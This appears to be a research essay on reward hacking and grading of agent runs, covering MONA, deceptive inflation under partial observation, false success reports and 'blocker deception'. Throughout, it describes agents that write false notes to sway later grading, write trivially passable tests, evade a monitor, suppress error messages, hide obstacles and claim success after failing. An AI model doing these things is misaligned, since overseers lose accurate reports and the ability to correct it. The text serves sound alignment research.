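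The case for supervising process rests on several advantages, and a whole-run grade keeps some better than others. One is that a supervisor can penalise an agent for reaching a good result by bad means. A whole-run grader can also do this if it notices the bad means. In the refund example, it can take off points for the skipped eligibility check even though the customer received the right sum.

Another advantage is that every rewarded step has to make sense to the overseer beforehand. With a whole-run grade, a grader who has seen the result can give credit for a strange step that turned out well without understanding why it worked.

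Supervising steps also shows where an error occurred. A whole-run grader may identify the faulty step in its written reasons, but the score doesn't include that information, and group-relative training then gives every action in the run the same credit.

Finally, process supervision is supposed to stop the agent from benefiting from early steps that corrupt a later evaluation. This is the hardest advantage to keep. Experiments at Google DeepMind show that an agent can still benefit from such steps even when every step gets its own score.

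### Reward hacks that take more than one step

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward.

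Suppose a refund agent writes a note in a customer's file saying a manager has approved an exception, and later cites the note when it pays an ineligible refund. The note doesn't raise the agent's score by itself, but without it the refund would look wrong. By writing the note, the agent has changed the evidence a grader will use to judge the refund.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ to maximise the current reward plus all expected future rewards:

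r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the future rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. If the agent writes a false note that makes a later refund look legitimate, the refund adds nothing to the reward for writing the note.

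Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has reason to influence under each kind of training. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this holds exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, such chains run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, later rewards don't count for the current action, so the agent has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval, but not over any later state or reward.

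The theorem does not rule out an agent manipulating the current approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. It also covers only what the reward encourages, so an agent could still carry out the first half of a hack by accident, or pursue a hack because of goals it acquired in some other way.

### Tests that anything would pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step programming task in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

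One of the problems asks for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, each test is correct, but a program that always answers "true" passes them all. The table uses invented scores to show why the two training methods treat such tests differently. As in the experiment, the score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code.

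| Tests | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Too easy | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA. Ordinary training taught agents to write easy tests, including sets in which every test had the same answer. These agents got high measured reward, but their code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The agents trained with MONA got lower measured reward but wrote better code.

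Both methods used the same score for each step, so the hack came from letting the reward for the code count toward the choice of tests, not from a lack of step-level feedback. Giving the test score more weight wouldn't have fixed this, because the easy tests were correct and already earned full marks.

The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. It had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had room to improve it. MONA can't stop the agent from cheating within a single step, such as by writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

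Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other settings. In a simulated loan-review task, ordinary training led an agent to pass forbidden information from its first step to its second in a form that a monitor missed, but training with MONA did not. The third setting was a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. An agent that blocks the camera first can earn the reward twice. Using the released data for this game, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and did what the designers intended 99.9 percent of the time.

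### Approval that depends on how things turn out

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the score of the copy's final decision as the approval for that step. Reward hacking returned even though the agent was still optimising only one step at a time, because it learned to write its first step to sway the frozen copy.

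They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| What the overseer bases approval on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| A forecast of the action's value if the agent carries on | The agent can use only plans whose value the overseer can see |
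| A forecast by someone more capable, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| What happens when the overseer finishes the task | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| What happens when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can exploit anything the simulator includes |
| What happens when the agent finishes the task for real | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

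Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer's own forecast of the action's value will be the right choice in many cases. They leave it to others to measure how quickly safety declines down the list.

Heath began to address this in March 2026 by replacing the perfect approval in the grid game with approval from trained classifiers. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that can barely play has little chance to hack. Training the classifiers also requires someone who can already recognise the hack, because the approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. This limits what the result shows about MONA, which is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

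### Where this leaves a whole-run grade

None of these experiments used a whole-run grade, so its place on the list is an inference. Usually the agent actually carries out the task, the grader sees how it ended, and training applies the score to every action in the run. This setup matches the last row of the table. The grade lacks both of MONA's protections because it depends on the outcome and gives early steps credit for what they make possible later.

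A whole-run grader can still penalise what it detects. In the programming task, it could detect that all ten tests had the same answer. The model that scored the tests in the experiment was not instructed to check for this, so a good whole-run grader might have prevented this particular hack.

MONA doesn't need anyone to detect the hack. With a whole-run grade, by contrast, training discourages the versions of a hack that the grader catches and rewards the ones it misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

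Having the grader score every step wouldn't restore the protection by itself, as the easy tests showed. The protection depends more on whether the grader has seen the consequences when it judges a step, and on whether later scores count towards earlier actions.

### Hiding the ending from the grader

A developer could keep the whole-run grade but hide the ending from the grader. The grader then couldn't reward a run for its final result or be biased by it. But in a run of fifty steps, a grader who misses only the last one still sees the consequences of most of the others. Training would also still credit early steps for making later ones look good. The refund agent's false note would work just as well on a grader who never learns whether the customer was paid.

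*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating graders of agent runs, takes the idea further by having a model judge each step using only the information the agent had at that point. The model doesn't see later steps or its own verdicts on other steps. If a developer trained each action only on such a judgment, the result would be close to MONA, provided the judgment included a forecast of the action's usefulness. If the developer instead averaged the judgments into one grade for the run, the false note could again earn credit by making the refund look justified, even though each judgment would still be free of hindsight.

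Hiding the ending from a grader withholds useful information. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader can tell from the path alone. In 1,255 runs across 158 tasks, agents wrote tests for unfixed bugs. A test counted as good if it failed on the faulty code, passed once the real fix was in place, did so again when rerun, and still failed after an unrelated change. In the main comparison, neither the agents nor the graders saw the fix. Only 16.6 percent of the runs produced a good test.

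The researchers measured each grader by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random good run above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best grader, a model with 32 billion parameters, reached 0.728 without the official verdict on how the test had run on the faulty code. Adding that verdict raised its AUC by 0.103. The published counts imply that checking only whether the test failed on the faulty code, without reading the run, would give an AUC of about 0.75.

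The path still held some information that the verdict didn't. Yan and colleagues found that adding the 32-billion-parameter model's blind score to the verdict and the cost of the run raised the AUC by 0.050. The four smaller graders added between 0.014 and 0.023, which could be due to chance. Simple counts of what the agent did, such as how many files it read and how often it ran a test, provided more than half of the large grader's gain.

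A developer who hides the ending therefore needs a strong grader, and may want to check the result separately to measure success. Yan and colleagues didn't train any agents on these scores, so their study can't show whether hiding the ending makes an agent less likely to cheat.

### When hindsight is the better judge

Judging in foresight has its own weakness, because an agent can influence the forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows each product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them. When the researchers trained a chatbot on simulated shoppers' ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

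Their alternative is to show the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the television meets the shopper's needs, before asking for a rating. They tested chatbots trained both ways on 200 people. True utility is −1 for a product that fails the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
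|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought, so a grader who saw only the conversation would have had little reason to prefer the honest one.

The two studies deal with different hacks, so this result contradicts the case for foresight less than it seems to. The false claim about the television is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. Liang and colleagues also kept the outcome out of the chatbot's control, since it could lie about the resolution but couldn't change it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can help against flattery, but object that it makes multi-step hacks possible.

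The choice between foresight and hindsight depends on what the agent can tamper with. If a refund grader gets the outcome from a bank record that the agent can't edit, hindsight exposes false promises at little risk. But if the outcome comes from the agent's own case notes, hindsight rewards the agent for writing notes that make the outcome look good.

### What foresight costs and what it leaves open

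An overseer that approves only actions it can foresee working will reject some excellent ideas. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. In Go, rejecting such a move would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a move that nobody understands might be brilliant or might be exploiting the score.

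The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behaviour if the approval reflects the true long-term value of each action, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do after the action. Real forecasts are noisier. In the grid game, agents with noisy approval had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, which made hacking more likely. In early 2025 the researchers thought AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and that better monitoring should come first.

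Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects the drawbacks of process-based supervision to become severe for advanced systems. An agent trained this way has no incentive to make the project succeed, because it is rewarded only for how its next step would look to an auditor. Many good steps also make sense only to someone who knows what has happened so far, so auditing one properly could take as much work as redoing the project up to that point. Whole-run grading has a practical advantage here, because reading the run once gives the grader the context for every step.

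There is also a dispute about how much safety short-sighted training provides. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 critique by Richard Ngo, who questions the value of such training. One reason for doubt is mathematical. If M(s, a) is the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, one can define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

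An agent that maximises the long-run total of R will prefer exactly the actions that M rates highest. Every short-sighted scheme therefore has a far-sighted equivalent that favours the same behaviour, so short-sightedness alone can't explain why an agent is safe.

However, the equivalence assumes that the approvals are fixed. MONA is meant for cases where the agent's early actions can change how the overseer judges later ones, and in those cases the two kinds of training are no longer equivalent. Sceptics reply that an overseer has to imagine the later steps to approve the first. If it imagines a complicated plan in enough detail to judge it, it may also be deceived by whatever in the plan would have deceived it later. If it can't imagine that much detail, it can't train an agent to carry out such plans. Defenders of MONA need forecasts that are good enough to guide useful work but too coarse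 to deceive the overseer, and the small experiments so far can't show whether such forecasts are possible for complex tasks.

Byrnes accepts that this kind of training avoids reinforcing real-world power-seeking, but worries about the goals an agent may form during training. To predict what an auditor will approve, an agent has to think about the future, and it may come to care about the future for its own sake. Training would strengthen those preferences as long as they helped with the next audit. They could then guide the agent in a situation that training never covered, and a bad grade afterwards might come too late.

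## What does training reward when the grader sees only part of the run?

A transcript never holds the whole run. A command can change a file's permissions without printing anything, and a phone can show an error message between two screenshots. Developers also trim long tool results and drop screenshots that seem irrelevant. Even an untrimmed log may have thousands of lines, so a grader can miss the one that matters. OpenAI notes that when coding models summarise a long session to save space, each summary can leave out why a fix failed. Those summaries are for the agent's own use, but a grader that read one instead of the transcript would miss the same details.

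Sometimes the agent also decides what gets recorded. On many systems, adding `2>/dev/null` to a command discards its error messages. If a failure leaves no trace, the grader has to guess what happened, and the agent's reward depends on that guess.

### How good a run looks

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes how a grader's partial view of the run affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent trains on a reward function learned from people's comparisons.

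Let s stand for everything that happened in a run and G(s) for its true value, which is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The grader sees only the observations O(s). From these, the grader forms a belief B, which gives each possible run s′ a probability of being the one that took place. The run's apparent value is its expected value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = sum over all possible runs s′ of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

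The grader is more likely to prefer whichever of two runs has the higher apparent value, following the same logistic rule as in the partial-return model. A training method that assumes the grader saw everything will therefore learn G_obs instead of G, and the agent will learn to produce runs that look good. Lang and colleagues analysed comparisons between runs, but scoring each run at its apparent value creates the same incentive.

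The grader can be wrong about a run in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

### A silent log

Suppose an agent has to install a program, and the grader sees only the log. A success is worth 5 and a failure that the agent reports openly is worth 0. An unreported failure is worth −1, because the user carries on as if the program worked. A silent log could mean a success or an unreported failure. The grader thinks success is 60 percent likely, so every silent log gets

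0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6

The agent can also print visible proof of a success, but the clutter costs the user 1, so that run is worth only 4.

| Run | True value | Grade | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, silent log | 5 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Success with visible proof | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, reported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, unreported | −1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

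When the installation fails, the agent gets a better grade by hiding the failure, even though hiding it makes the run worse. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. An agent shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference agent if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher than the reference agent's.

When the installation succeeds, the agent gets a better grade by printing proof, which again makes the run worse. This is *overjustification*, where the grader underestimates the agent's runs by less on average than it does the reference agent's, but the average true value of the runs is also lower. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

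If the installation succeeds half the time, the best agent reports its failures and stays quiet about its successes. Its runs are worth 2.5 on average but get an average grade of 1.3. An agent trained on the grades learns to prove its successes and hide its failures. Its runs are worth 1.5 on average but get an average grade of 3.3.

### Why one of the two must happen

Lang and colleagues prove a theorem for deterministic observations, where the same events always produce the same record, although different events can produce identical records. Suppose the truly best agent outperforms the agent whose runs look best, but its own runs look worse. Then the best-looking agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

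The reasoning is short. For any agent,

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking agent has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best agent, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. In the example, this difference rises from −1.2 to 1.8. The difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with the higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower true value is called overjustification. Determinism matters for the earlier claim that training learns the apparent value.

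The theorem doesn't predict the size of either effect. The definitions also don't require intent, so an agent can show deceptive inflation simply because training favoured silent logs.

### A more suspicious grader

Making the grader more suspicious discourages the agent from hiding failures but encourages it to print needless proof of success. If the grader assigns probability p to success when a log is silent, it gives that log a grade of 6p − 1. Training then rewards hiding a failure if p is above 1/6, and printing needless proof if p is below 5/6. Between those values the agent learns both habits, and no fixed value of p prevents both.

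Lang and colleagues found similar switches when they simulated two installation tasks. In one, the agent could install the graphics software CUDA and suppress any error messages. It learned to do so unless the grader was suspicious enough of a silent log, and the switch came exactly where the theory predicted. In the other, the agent had to install NumPy, a Python library whose default installation printed nothing when it succeeded. The agent learned to skip the installation when the grader trusted silence, and to print a long log when the grader distrusted it. The theory correctly predicted the agent's behavior in this task in all but four settings.

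The graders in these simulations saw the output of commands but not the commands. A whole-run grader that also sees the commands could notice that the agent had discarded its error messages. MONA alone doesn't prevent this if the overseer can't see the step where the agent discards them, because hiding an error takes only one step.

The gap between apparent and true value would also close, on average, if the grader knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and training makes it harder because the agent keeps changing. By the end of the example, every success comes with proof, so a silent log always means a hidden failure, but a grader that still holds its original belief gives a silent log 2.6.

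### Correcting for the grader's view

A developer who knows what the grader sees, and what the grader believes about the rest, can try to work back from the grades to the true values. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them, while training with this correction found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour.

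The installation example shows how information can run out. Let x be the value of a silent success and y the value of an unreported failure. Even if the developer knows the grader's 60 percent belief, the grade for silent logs reveals only that

0.6x + 0.4y = 2.6

The true values, 5 and −1, fit this equation, but so do 1 and 5. A developer who settled on 1 and 5 would train the agent to hide its failures. Other runs may show which pair is right. If they show that printing proof always lowers a run's value by 1, then a silent success must be worth 5, since a proven one is worth 4, and y must be −1.

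In general, ambiguity remains if the developer could change some runs' values without changing any apparent value and still write each run's value as a sum of step rewards. If no such change is possible, enough comparisons determine the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Lang and colleagues show that the NumPy task has no such ambiguity. The CUDA task does, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. In one version of the task, the corrected method still taught the agent to hide errors.

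The main objection to this remedy is that it assumes the developer knows the grader's belief. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the belief cause only small mistakes about the values, provided there is no ambiguity. But a developer's estimate may be far off, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, or combining partial views, which are easier to get, with some full ones. For a refund agent, a full view could mean looking up the payment in the bank's records for a sample of runs.

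Their analysis also leaves out what the agent tells the grader. They assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, but a support agent usually ends its run with a message about what it did.

### Success reports after a failure

An agent's last message is often wrong when a run fails. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs by models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A *false success* is a run in which the agent claims to have completed an action but the environment's state shows otherwise. Advani identified these runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" and for admissions of failure.

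| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A word search can't show whether the agent did what it claimed. If an agent cancels a reservation against policy and truthfully tells the customer it did, the run fails and could count as a false success. Human reviewers agreed with 92 of the 100 false-success labels they checked, so such cases are probably a minority.

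The telecom result fits the idea that agents make fewer false reports when someone else can check. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can verify the result, whereas in the other two domains only the agent can change the database. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can check, and its tasks differ in other ways too.

Advani found more false successes in AppWorld, where the agent records either "success" or "fail" when it finishes, so no word search is needed. The agent recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. This figure excludes runs that ended without a record and all runs from two agent designs that always record "success".

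Model graders had trouble spotting these reports. Advani gave five models 295 of the τ²-bench runs and tried several prompts. No combination of model and prompt got an AUC above 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the grader the full task specification didn't help, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which raised its AUC from 0.576 to 0.640. Three of the other four models also improved without the message, one of them barely. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

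Advani also compared the graders' scores for false successes and honest failures, which should both count as failures. The honest run got the worse score in about 70 to 82 percent of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. If a developer used these scores as rewards, an agent that had failed would usually get a higher reward by claiming success, just as the agent in the example gets 2.6 instead of 0.

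Advani recommends simple statistical detectors trained on labelled runs. One that used word frequencies had an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The paper also reports that when reviewers check 10 percent of runs, the detector finds 72 percent of false successes and the best model grader only 13 percent. That comparison is unfair to the grader because its test runs included a much higher share of false successes, roughly 45 percent compared with about 7 percent for the detector, based on the published precision and recall. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect grader that flags 10 percent of runs can find only about 22 percent of them. The detector still has the higher AUC, which doesn't depend on these proportions.

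A detector that relies on wording would be risky to use as a reward, though. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the detectors and the model graders changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. An agent trained on that reward could learn to write in the same confident style.

### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent can also mislead a grader without making a false claim. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behavior "blocker deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds this less reassuring than it sounds because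 he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

A grader that reads only the report can't tell that a file was missing, so it treats the run much like the silent log. A whole-run grader may find the failed attempt to open the file if the transcript includes it and the grader compares it with the report. Developers can also improve the report itself. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can mention obstacles when told to.

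Neither Advani's results nor OpenAI's show that grading taught the models to report this way. Advani studied finished runs, not training. Some false reports may be honest mistakes. The model with the highest rate, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. However, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, Denison et al. and Wen et al., as evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have a partial view or too little time. A developer could test whether this happens with whole-run grades by training copies of one agent with graders that differ only in whether they see the obstacles, then counting how often each copy reports them.
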